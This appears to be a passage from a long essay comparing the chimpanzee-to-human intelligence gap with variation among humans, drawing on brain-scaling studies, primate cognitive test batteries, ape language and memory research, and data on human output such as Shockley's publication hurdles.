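The choice of exponent can even change which gap is larger by ratio. Here are the two ratios of relative brain size for several exponents, using the masses above:

| Exponent b | Chimpanzee ÷ mouse | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
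|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction for body size) | 975 | 3.5 |
| 0.27 | 121 | 3.1 |
| 2/3 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3/4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

People weigh only about one and a half times as much as chimpanzees, so correcting for body size barely changes the human column. The mouse column shrinks sharply as the exponent used in the correction rises. With an exponent above 0.77, the step from chimpanzee to human would be larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee even on a log scale, but the usual exponents are slightly lower.

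The exponent 0.27 comes from *A farewell to EQ*, which estimated how much more brain a larger body needs for the same cognitive ability. It compared males and females within primate species in which one sex is much larger, assuming that the sexes are about equally clever. The resulting measure fitted primates' cognitive test results better than EQ did. The study covered only primates, so applying its exponent to mice is a guess, but if the exponent is even roughly right for them, Jerison's formula removes far too much of the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

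### A curve on log axes

Venditti and colleagues questioned whether the species lie on a straight line at all. They fitted models to the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species, allowing for shared ancestry, and found that the relationship curves even on log axes. Their equation adds a squared term:

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass) + c × (log(body mass))²

with c at about −0.019. The slope therefore falls by about 0.04 with every tenfold increase in body mass. By their estimate, brain size responds about 44% less to body size in the largest mammals than in the smallest.

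A single curve for all mammals fitted better than a separate straight line for each order (rodents, primates, carnivores and so on). Biologists had thought the lines had different slopes because brain evolution followed different rules in each order. The new explanation is that the slopes differ mainly because the animals differ in size.

Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) extended the analysis to 4,679 species, from insects to whales, in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kg. That is two thirds of what a straight line predicts (about 12 kg), but slightly more than the curve predicts (about 7 kg). Baker and colleagues traced the curve to variation within species. Among 376 vertebrate species, brain size tends to rise less steeply with body size within the larger species than within the smaller ones. The reason is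 still unclear. In the mammal study, the curve remained after metabolic rate was taken into account.

The curve gives whales and elephants a considerably higher EQ than Jerison's straight line, which makes their EQ too low. It has little effect on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, because the two species have similar body masses. Humans are still far above the curve, and Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed at about 23 times the mammalian background rate on the branch leading to humans.

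### Which measure predicts how well primates do

To find out whether any of these measures correlates with intelligence, researchers need test results from many species. For *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) searched the literature on nonhuman primates up to 2001 and found 30 usable procedures covering nine kinds of problem. In one kind, an animal had to work out which of several crossing strings led to food. In another, it had to move food past obstacles. One such experiment used 40 bent-wire problems, and seven chimpanzees did better than 16 macaques on every type.

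Deaner and colleagues ranked the animals within each procedure and used a statistical model to test whether some of the 24 genera did better overall. Some did, with the great apes ahead of the other groups, and no genus did unusually well on just one kind of problem. Because the data were rankings, any spacing between the genera comes from the model, so the result can't show whether performance rises with brain mass or with its logarithm.

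In 2007 Deaner and other colleagues compared eight measures of brain size with these results. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted performance well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. In *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's summary of the study, Deaner said that some correction for body size is probably needed, since men have larger brains than women without a consistent difference in IQ, and few people think that elephants and whales are cleverer than we are. He objected to removing the whole effect of body size.

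MacLean and colleagues (2014) reached a similar result with new experiments. They gave 36 species two problems that required self-control, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than relative brain volume. This is stronger evidence than a collection of old studies because the researchers could plan the comparison, but the two tasks test only a small part of intelligence.

Evidence from life in the wild gives more support to relative brain size. In *Primate encephalization*, Lefebvre (2012) reviewed 26 comparative studies and found that brain size corrected for body size correlated with more aspects of primates' lives than any other measure. However, these included metabolic rate and the pace of juvenile development, which are not measures of intelligence. *Whatever you want*, a paper on the inconsistent results in this field, adds that body size accounts for over 90% of the variation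 in brain size among primates. Measures that correct for body size therefore depend on the less than 10% that remains.

A correlation between brain size and test results also doesn't show that the extra brain tissue is for cognition. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) found that primates with larger brains also have more complex senses and movements, which correlate with brain size about as strongly as cognition does. So brain mass is a fair guide to which primates will do better on tests, but a brain with 3.5 times the mass need not have 3.5 times the thinking power.

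### Elephants, whales and birds

*From fossils to mind* notes that only humans, whales and elephants have brains heavier than 700 g. A sperm whale's brain weighs nearly six times as much as a person's, but because its body weighs 45 tonnes, its EQ is about the same as a mouse's. It is hard to believe that sperm whales are either far more intelligent than humans or only as intelligent as mice. EQ also ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, which do better on cognitive tests.

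Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together is the best guide to cognitive ability. The elephant brain is a problem for that proposal because it has three times as many neurons as ours. Of these, 97.5% are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, among other things. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggested that elephants need them to control the trunk or to process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human one but only a third as many neurons, and they concluded that cognitive ability depends on cortical neurons.

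That may be right, but they already knew the elephant's count when they reached this version of the hypothesis, so the elephant is weak evidence for it. Elephants also rank below chimpanzees by cortical neuron count, and humans do not rank first. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the usual human figure. Researchers know almost nothing about how clever pilot whales are, so one can treat this as either a counterexample or a reason to test them.

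Crows and parrots, by contrast, have brains of only 1 to 25 g, yet *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* describes them as matching chimpanzees on cognitive tests. Part of the explanation is that their neurons are densely packed. Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*. But a 25-gram bird brain would still have only about as many neurons as a 50-gram primate brain, and a chimpanzee's brain weighs nearly eight times that. Birds may have more of their neurons in regions that matter for cognition, or the tests may miss much of what chimpanzees can do. Either way, the total number of neurons is a poor measure for comparing the intelligence of such different animals.

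### Whether the human brain is an enlarged primate brain

Yudkowsky's case depends on chimpanzee and human brains differing in design, but many neuroscientists think the main difference is quantitative. The human brain stands out for its number of neurons, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere.

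In the first table, a macaque has about 73 million neurons per gram of brain and a human about 64 million, although the human brain is 15 times as heavy. A mouse has nearly 180 million per gram. Neuron density falls as brains get larger in rodents, but hardly at all in primates, so a primate lineage whose brain becomes three times as heavy gets about three times as many neurons.

The human brain also differs from the chimpanzee's in its proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and other complex thought, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. It also cites a study that mapped chimpanzee brains onto human ones and found extra growth in the prefrontal cortex and part of the temporal lobe.

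They are weaker evidence of a new design. Lefebvre notes that frontal tissue grows faster than the rest of the neocortex across primates, so an ordinary primate brain of human size should have a larger frontal share. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* finds few qualitative anatomical differences between the brains of humans and other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people use for language, have counterparts in other species. The review describes many differences in cell types and gene activity, but several of its examples are differences between primates and rodents, not between humans and chimpanzees.

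Even if the prefrontal cortex is the part that matters, the gap between chimpanzees and humans remains modest on a log scale. If the neocortex grows in proportion to the whole brain, a person has about six times as much prefrontal cortex as a chimpanzee (3.5 × 30/17), a gap of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.54 for the whole brain.

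## What apes, monkeys and children do on the same tests

Brain measurements don't show what an animal can do, so psychologists have given humans and other primates the same problems and counted how many each species solves. The human lead over chimpanzees ranges from nothing to almost the full scale, depending on the problem, and chimpanzees do better than humans on some problems.

### Toddlers and apes

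Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half in the best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and included keeping track of food under moving cups, picking the cup that rattled and reaching food with a stick. The other six concerned other individuals and included copying a demonstration, following someone's gaze and working out which cup a person was trying to open.

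Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations of human intelligence. If a bigger brain improves every kind of thinking, children should lead apes by a similar amount on physical and social tasks. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from each other, young children should lead mainly on the social tasks. The results fitted the second explanation. Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical trials, but children scored 74% on the social trials and chimpanzees 36%. Orangutans scored 59% on the physical trials and 33% on the social ones.

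Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but each did much better than the other on some of them. Chimpanzees got the food with the stick 74% of the time and children 23%. Children were better at finding food from the noise it made (85% against 61%) or from the bump it made under a cloth or board (83% against 68%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

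The gap between children's and chimpanzees' social scores depends heavily on one task of three trials, in which a person demonstrated how to solve a simple problem. Children succeeded on 86% of these trials and chimpanzees on 10%. The overall social score is the average of three groups of tasks, and this task is the only one in its group. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

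The tie also results partly from the study's design. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal *Science* as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. Adults would presumably have got nearly everything right. So the tie shows only that children pull ahead on social tasks earlier than on physical ones, not that humans and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning.

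Herrmann and colleagues also measured how much individuals varied relative to their species' average, and found no significant difference between the three species. This surprised them, because apes are genetically more varied than people. The result is slight evidence against an unusually wide range among humans, but only for toddlers and simple tasks.

### Monkeys and lemurs on the same tasks

Other researchers have since given these tasks, known as the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to animals with much smaller brains. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species of lemur. One was the grey mouse lemur, whose brain has a volume of 1.6 millilitres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee.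 Of the animals in these comparisons, the mouse lemur is the closest to a mouse in brain size, with a brain only about four times as large.

The table gives the average percentage of correct responses. "Theory of mind" here means working out what others see or want. The last column shows what an animal would score by choosing at random, based on the chance levels Schmitt and colleagues list for each task.

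| Group of tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Baboons | Macaques | Mouse lemurs | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 69 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 50 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 46 | 46 | 44 | 38 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 69 | 53 | 52 | 33 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 57 | 59 | 44 | 30 |

(Fichtel and colleagues print 51% for the mouse lemurs' theory of mind and 44% for another species, the ruffed lemur, but the scores on the separate tasks show that the two figures have changed places.)

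On the social tasks, these scores put toddlers far above the seven nonhuman species, which do not differ significantly from each other overall. That would make the step from chimpanzee to human much larger than the step from lemur to chimpanzee. On the physical tasks, there is no gap between toddlers and chimpanzees, but there is a clear one between chimpanzees and lemurs.

Neither research team concluded that monkeys or lemurs are as clever as apes. Schmitt and colleagues pointed out that many of the tasks came from child psychology. The social tasks may have been too hard, and the physical ones too easy, to show a difference between monkeys and apes. Some tasks can also be solved by a shortcut. For example, an animal can find the cup that a person is trying to open by choosing the one nearest the person's hand, without understanding what the person wants. The macaques' high score for theory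 of mind may reflect only this shortcut. And with only five baboons, the tests could easily miss a real difference between baboons and apes.

Dexterity also affects scores. All the monkeys failed the stick task, although wild long-tailed macaques crack oysters and crabs with stones. Chimpanzees scored significantly higher than both monkey species on causality, but the difference disappeared when Schmitt and colleagues left out the stick task. Lemurs and monkeys may have done badly at social learning for a similar reason, since they had to shake a tube or push a stick into it after watching a human do so. Fichtel and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a demonstrator of the animal's own species.

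Bird studies give equally puzzling results. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens do about as well as great apes. But four species of parrot failed to solve the tasks, and Fichtel and colleagues suspect the parrots chose at random.

### Why the scores do not give a distance

Lucky guesses make gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose an animal knows which of two cups to choose on a fraction k of the trials and guesses on the rest. Its score will be

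k + (1 − k)/2,

so k is twice the score minus 1. On the task about a person's intentions, children scored 85% and chimpanzees 59%. By this formula, the children knew the answer on 70% of the trials and the chimpanzees on 18%. The difference has doubled from 26 percentage points to 52, and the ratio has risen from 1.4 to 3.9.

The correction assumes that animals try their best, but they may not when a random choice gets them food half the time. Fichtel and colleagues cite an experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task with nine options than with two, perhaps because guessing got them food less often.

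Easy tasks also squeeze gaps, because nobody can score above the maximum. *Where's the cookie?* compares monkeys, apes and dogs on five versions of a task in which they had to follow food as its container moved. These are the average scores on two versions, where 4 is the maximum:

| Version | Dogs | Monkeys | Apes | Dogs to monkeys | Monkeys to apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2.85 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
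| Version 4 | 1.65 | 2.84 | 3.75 | 1.19 | 0.91 |

In version 1, every ape got full marks, and the gap between dogs and monkeys was more than three times the gap between monkeys and apes. In version 4, which was harder for all three groups, the first gap was only 1.3 times the second. Some apes could probably have solved much harder problems than those in version 1, but they couldn't score higher than full marks.

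Very hard tasks also hide differences between species. No macaque or mouse lemur solved the social learning task, so we can't tell from this result whether the macaques came closer.

The choice of tasks limits the comparison even more. Researchers can only test apes and toddlers together on problems that both can attempt without instructions. This rules out reading, long division and almost everything else that separates adult humans most clearly from apes. It also rules out much of what wild apes do well, such as finding fruit in a forest. The species rank differently from task to task, so the tasks don't all measure the single ability that a log-odds scale requires. Schmitt and colleagues quote a warning from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, that a test given to two species may not be the same test for both.

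### Self-control in 36 species

*The evolution of self-control*, by MacLean and colleagues, covered 567 animals and used two simpler tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the second, an animal learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder and then faced a transparent one. It had to reach around to the side again, although it could now see the food straight ahead.

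The reported link between brain volume and success does not hold across all groups of animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that brain size correlated with success among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals, and that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the task with the moved food. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match apes at holding back an unhelpful movement, despite their far smaller brains.

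Holding back a movement also takes less self-control than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the database but disputes that the two tasks reveal how self-control evolved. MacLean and colleagues tested no humans, so their results can't show how large the gap is between people and any of the 36 species.

### Ayumu and memory for numerals

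In one experiment at Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to outperform university students. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared briefly on a screen before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, Ayumu and the students both succeeded about 80% of the time when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, the students' success rate fell to 40%, while Ayumu's remained close to 80%.

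But Ayumu had practised over many sessions, and the students hadn't at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students did substantially better than Ayumu after enough practice. So training alone can close a gap of 40 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between toddlers and chimpanzees on the social tasks.

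The wider dispute concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Researchers usually count its capacity in items, so the measure has a true zero. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) put the capacity of chimpanzees at 2 ± 1 items, about the level of a four- or five-year-old child, and the capacity of humans at 7 ± 2. Humans would then have 3.5 times the capacity of chimpanzees, or about half an order of magnitude more. Coincidentally, this is also roughly the ratio of their brain masses.

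Both numbers are uncertain, because Read first inferred the chimpanzee figure from how chimpanzees crack nuts, and another well-known estimate for humans is only four items. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a test in which chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compared their performance to that of seven-year-olds, according to SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*.

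The human lead ranges from none to a factor of 3.5, depending on which of these figures we compare. The unit also varies, since an item may be a box in one experiment and a word in another. Even within one experiment, memory may not be the only limit on the score. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), chimpanzees made more mistakes with longer lists of numerals even when the numerals stayed visible.

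### Kanzi and the limits of ape language

The human lead looks much larger in language. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, had the best-documented language skills of any ape. (Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are.) He learned a few hundred lexigrams, printed symbols that stand for words, which would be a respectable vocabulary for a two-year-old child. In 2016 Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms. The vocabulary gap is therefore about two orders of magnitude, compared with about half an order of magnitude for brain mass. But this compares the symbols Kanzi used with the words people recognise, and he also understood some spoken words for which he had no symbol.

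Kanzi also did well at understanding sentences. In a study published in 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him and a two-year-old girl, Alia, 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for either to have heard before. Kanzi responded correctly to 72% and Alia to 66%. The linguist Robert Truswell later looked at the requests that joined two objects with "and", such as a request to fetch two things. Kanzi got about a fifth of these right, while Alia got about two thirds. Kanzi may have picked out the important words and guessed the most sensible action, which often works without any grasp of how the words fit together.

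*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) describes a test of imagination modelled on experiments with children. Kanzi took part shortly before his death in March 2025. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups and then pretended to empty one. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi tended to point to the other cup. He might have believed that the cup really held juice, so Bastos and Krupenye also let him choose between real and pretend juice. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time. When they repeated the first test with a pretend grape, he identified its location on 68.9% of trials.

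This shows that at least one ape could keep track of things that weren't there. No one knows whether apes without Kanzi's unusual upbringing can do the same, but researchers hope to test some, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

### A general factor in apes

A single number, called the general factor, can summarise much of the variation in people's scores on different mental tests. If the same factor existed in other primates, it would strengthen the case for placing them and humans on one scale.

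There is some evidence for it across species. Deaner and colleagues had already found that some groups of primates do better than others on many kinds of problems. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. After they adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species, the five measures were still correlated with one another, and the combined score correlated with brain volume. But the score comes from counts of reports about nonhuman primates, so it doesn't measure the gap between apes and humans.

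The evidence for a general factor within species is more mixed. In 2010 Herrmann and other colleagues analysed the scores of their 106 chimpanzees and found one factor for spatial tasks and another for everything else, instead of a single general factor. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 other chimpanzees and did find a general factor. They attributed about half of its variation to genes. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik concluded that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still need to show that the statistical factor measures intelligence and not, for example, motivation.

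Individual apes seem to differ in lasting ways. Manuel Bohn and colleagues gave captive great apes the same five tasks repeatedly, and reported in 2023 that four measured stable differences between individuals. Apes that were good at one task also tended to be good at others.

Even a reliable general score for chimpanzees would, like IQ, compare individuals only with members of their own species. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* (2025) describes a general score that is the mean of a chimpanzee's results on 13 tasks, each expressed in standard deviations above or below the chimpanzee average. Because the score is relative to that average, it can't be used to compare chimpanzees with humans or mice.

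### A difference of degree or of kind

Charles Darwin held that the minds of humans and other animals differ in degree and not in kind. The primatologist Frans de Waal defended this view in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), which treats human cognition as one variety of animal cognition. He pointed to the many abilities, such as making tools, that were once thought unique to humans until scientists found them in other animals. He also argued that many comparisons are unfair to apes. The experimenter is human, so children deal with a member of their own species, often with a parent beside them, while apes deal with a member of another species through a barrier.

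Herrmann and colleagues replied to this objection that, in earlier experiments with the same social tasks, apes had not performed significantly differently with a human than with another ape. The apes in their study were also bolder than the children with new people and objects. Fear therefore probably doesn't explain the apes' low scores, though apes may still find human signals harder to read.

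Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that there is a break between human and animal minds. They accept that animals notice similarities and learn rules about what they perceive. In their view, only humans can reason about relations between relations, for instance by seeing that two identical circles match two identical squares because the shapes within each pair are the same. They think this ability also underlies grammar, analogy and reasoning about hidden causes.

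Baboons and pigeons can learn to sort displays of 16 pictures into "all the same" and "all different", but their accuracy falls sharply when the displays have only two pictures. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals respond to how varied a display looks rather than understanding sameness. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match one pair of objects to another by whether the objects in each pair are the same, but Penn and colleagues believe that this too requires only comparing how varied the pairs are. Their argument is weaker because it is hard to see what result on such a task would convince them. Kanzi's trouble with requests containing "and" is better evidence for a break between humans and other apes, because Alia managed those requests far more often even though her overall score was lower than his.

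Some newer results narrow the proposed break. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees chose between boxes after one clue about hidden food, then received a second clue and could change their choice. They usually changed only if the new evidence was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief predicts. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes the hardest version, in which a chimpanzee heard a rattle in a box and took it for food, but then the experimenter pulled out a stone. The chimpanzee immediately switched to the other box, although nothing about that box had changed.

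Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees weigh pieces of evidence against each other. This counts against the view that apes only react to what they see and hear. It counts less against Penn and colleagues' view, since the task requires neither grammar nor analogy. Schleihauf thinks that humans differ in that they give each other reasons and ask for them.

The dispute over degree and kind doesn't settle how large the gap is. If apes completely lack some ability, they score zero on it, and no ratio or log scale can express the human lead. If the difference is only one of degree, it may still be enormous, like the difference in weight between an elephant and a mouse.

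## How much people differ from one another

To compare the gap between humans and other primates with the differences among people, we also need to know how much people vary. David Wechsler, an American psychologist whose name is still on widely used IQ tests, tried to measure this in 1935. For each trait, he divided the value of the 999th person in a thousand by the value of the 2nd.

### Wechsler's ratios

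Wechsler drew on about 90 studies, one of which covered 96,239 American soldiers. He left out the 1st and the 1,000th person because such extreme values are unreliable, and he avoided standard deviations because few of the traits followed a bell curve. These are some of the ratios listed in William Stephenson's 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler's book:

| Trait | 999th person ÷ 2nd person |
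|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning test | 3.81 |

(The review gives the soldiers' heights as 152.6 and 164.9 cm, but a ratio of 1.28 requires about 195 cm for the taller man.)

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us believe. A few years earlier he had suggested that no ratio exceeds 2.718, the mathematical constant e, but the ratio for the learning test is higher. He also found that the ratios clustered around 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52. Each of these is 1.26 times the one before, so on a log scale they are equally spaced, a tenth of an order of magnitude apart. Stephenson, also a psychologist, wondered whether the limit and the clusters both came from Wechsler's liking for neat numbers.

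The ratio for IQ has no clear meaning, because IQ has no true zero. Wechsler's 2.30 is an IQ of 140 divided by an IQ of 61. If test makers had set the average at 200 and kept the same steps, the same two people would score 240 and 161, and the ratio would be 1.49. On a scale where scores double with every 15 IQ points, it would be nearly 40. Many IQs in the 1930s were ratios of mental age to actual age, but a year of mental age, like an IQ point, is not a fixed unit of intelligence.

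Stephenson accepted the small ratios for bodies but not for minds. University College London gave an intelligence test to some 400 applicants a year, and he put the 2nd and 999th scores at 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He thought that testing a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds, and that a longer test would widen the gap between the brilliant and the slow.

A longer test would widen the difference between the two students' scores but not the ratio. If both keep up their pace on a test twice as long, they score 100 and 800, and the ratio is still 8. The time allowed for each question has more influence on how unequal people appear. The ratio can be enormous when the time is so short that the slowest students get almost nothing right, and it approaches 1 when the time is generous and the questions are easy, because everyone gets nearly full marks.

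### Differences in brain volume and DNA

Brain volume has a true zero. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander cited a range of 1,050 to 1,500 cm³ among 46 men, compared with 275 to 500 cm³ for chimpanzees. He concluded that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. According to Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?*, however, the 46 adults included both sexes, and the men ranged from 1,053 to 1,499 cm³ and the women from 975 to 1,398 cm³.

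Here are the comparisons for a chimpanzee with a 400 cm³ brain:

| Gap | Volumes (cm³) | Difference (cm³) | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest man | 1,050 to 1,500 | 450 | 0.15 |
| Chimpanzee to smallest man | 400 to 1,050 | 650 | 0.42 |
| Smallest to largest adult | 975 to 1,499 | 524 | 0.19 |
| Chimpanzee to smallest adult | 400 to 975 | 575 | 0.39 |

When the differences are measured by subtraction, Alexander is roughly right, especially once the women are included. On a log scale, the gap down to the chimpanzee is 2.7 times the range among the men and about twice the range among all 46 adults.

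A sample of 46 also misses the extremes. The Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev and the French writer Anatole France were both celebrated, but Turgenev's brain weighed 2,021 g after his death and France's weighed 1,017 g. That gap of 1,004 g is slightly larger than the 960 g difference between a typical human brain and a typical chimpanzee's.

Among healthy people, brain volume correlates only weakly with test scores. Scientific American puts the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4, but Gideon Nave and colleagues in 2019 and Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2022 found values closer to 0.2 in later, much larger studies. With correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, people whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average would score only 6 to 12 IQ points above the mean. Alexander suspected that most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, in which case people vary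 more in intelligence than in brain volume. The weak correlation is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much more they vary.

DNA fits Yudkowsky's picture better. Two people differ at roughly one position in 1,000, and a person and a chimpanzee at roughly one in 100, according to the physicist Stephen Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). The gap between the species is about ten times the difference between two people. But this comparison counts every position equally, including the many that have nothing to do with the brain.

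### Scientific papers and Shockley's eight hurdles

People differ much more in some kinds of output. In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, published statistics on the papers and patents of laboratory researchers. AI Impacts notes that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

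Shockley's explanation was that a researcher must clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists eight of them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with revisions. If a researcher's chance of clearing the first hurdle is p₁, the second p₂ and so on, then the rate of publishing is proportional to

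p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈.

Modest advantages multiply quickly:

| Advantage at every hurdle | Calculation | Papers compared with an average researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1⁸ | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 1.2⁸ | 4.3 times |
| One third | 1.333⁸ | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.5⁸ | 25.6 times |

A researcher who is a third better at everything therefore publishes ten times as much. On a log scale, multiplication becomes addition, and each advantage of a third adds an eighth of an order of magnitude. Sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, so the logarithm of output should follow one too. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a log-normal distribution, which *Leaky Pipelines* describes as the multiplicative counterpart of the bell curve.

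If the eight skills were unrelated, only one researcher in 256 would be above average at all of them. If the skills are correlated, as scores on mental tests are, such people are more common and output varies more widely. Weakness in a single skill can ruin a researcher's output, though a collaborator may help with it.

Another explanation, offered by readers of the blog post, is that early success brings money, students and collaborators, which lead to more success, so two equally able researchers can end up with very different output. The shape of the curve may not show which explanation is right. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort output curves into four types and tie each type to its own mechanism. But *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* warns that a skewed distribution doesn't reveal its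 cause, and both Shockley's hurdles and accumulating success can produce a log-normal curve.

### Output in ordinary jobs

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, collected studies of how much individual workers produce. After correcting for measurement error and for the fact that employers don't hire everyone, they found standard deviations of about 19%, 32% and 48% of average output in jobs of low, medium and high complexity. Sales jobs varied considerably more. If output followed a bell curve, workers two standard deviations from the average would compare as follows:

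| Complexity of job | Standard deviation | Output of a weak worker | Output of a strong worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 62% of average | 138% of average | 2.2 |
| Medium | 32% | 36% of average | 164% of average | 4.6 |
| High | 48% | 4% of average | 196% of average | 49 |

The ratio of 49 comes from wrongly assuming that output follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 48%, a bell curve would imply that some professionals have negative output, and Hunter and colleagues did not find a bell curve in the most complex jobs. A log-normal curve with the same standard deviation gives a ratio of about 6.

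The top 1%'s share of total output depends less on the weakest workers. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, estimate that among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write about 4% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the total value.

For less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of total output, but this appears to be about twice the correct figure. On a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 32% of average output, they produce 1 + 2.67 × 0.32 = 1.85 times the average, or 1.85% of the total. The top 1% of cooks are therefore nearly twice as productive as the average cook, while the best scientists write four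 times as many papers as the average scientist.

### What output data show about the human range

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts uses such data to argue that the human range is wide. It cites Shockley and a disputed claim that programmers' productivity varies by an order of magnitude. It also cites a year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. Most of the people in these examples were probably above average already. AI Impacts suggests that the range between mediocre ability and genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre ability.

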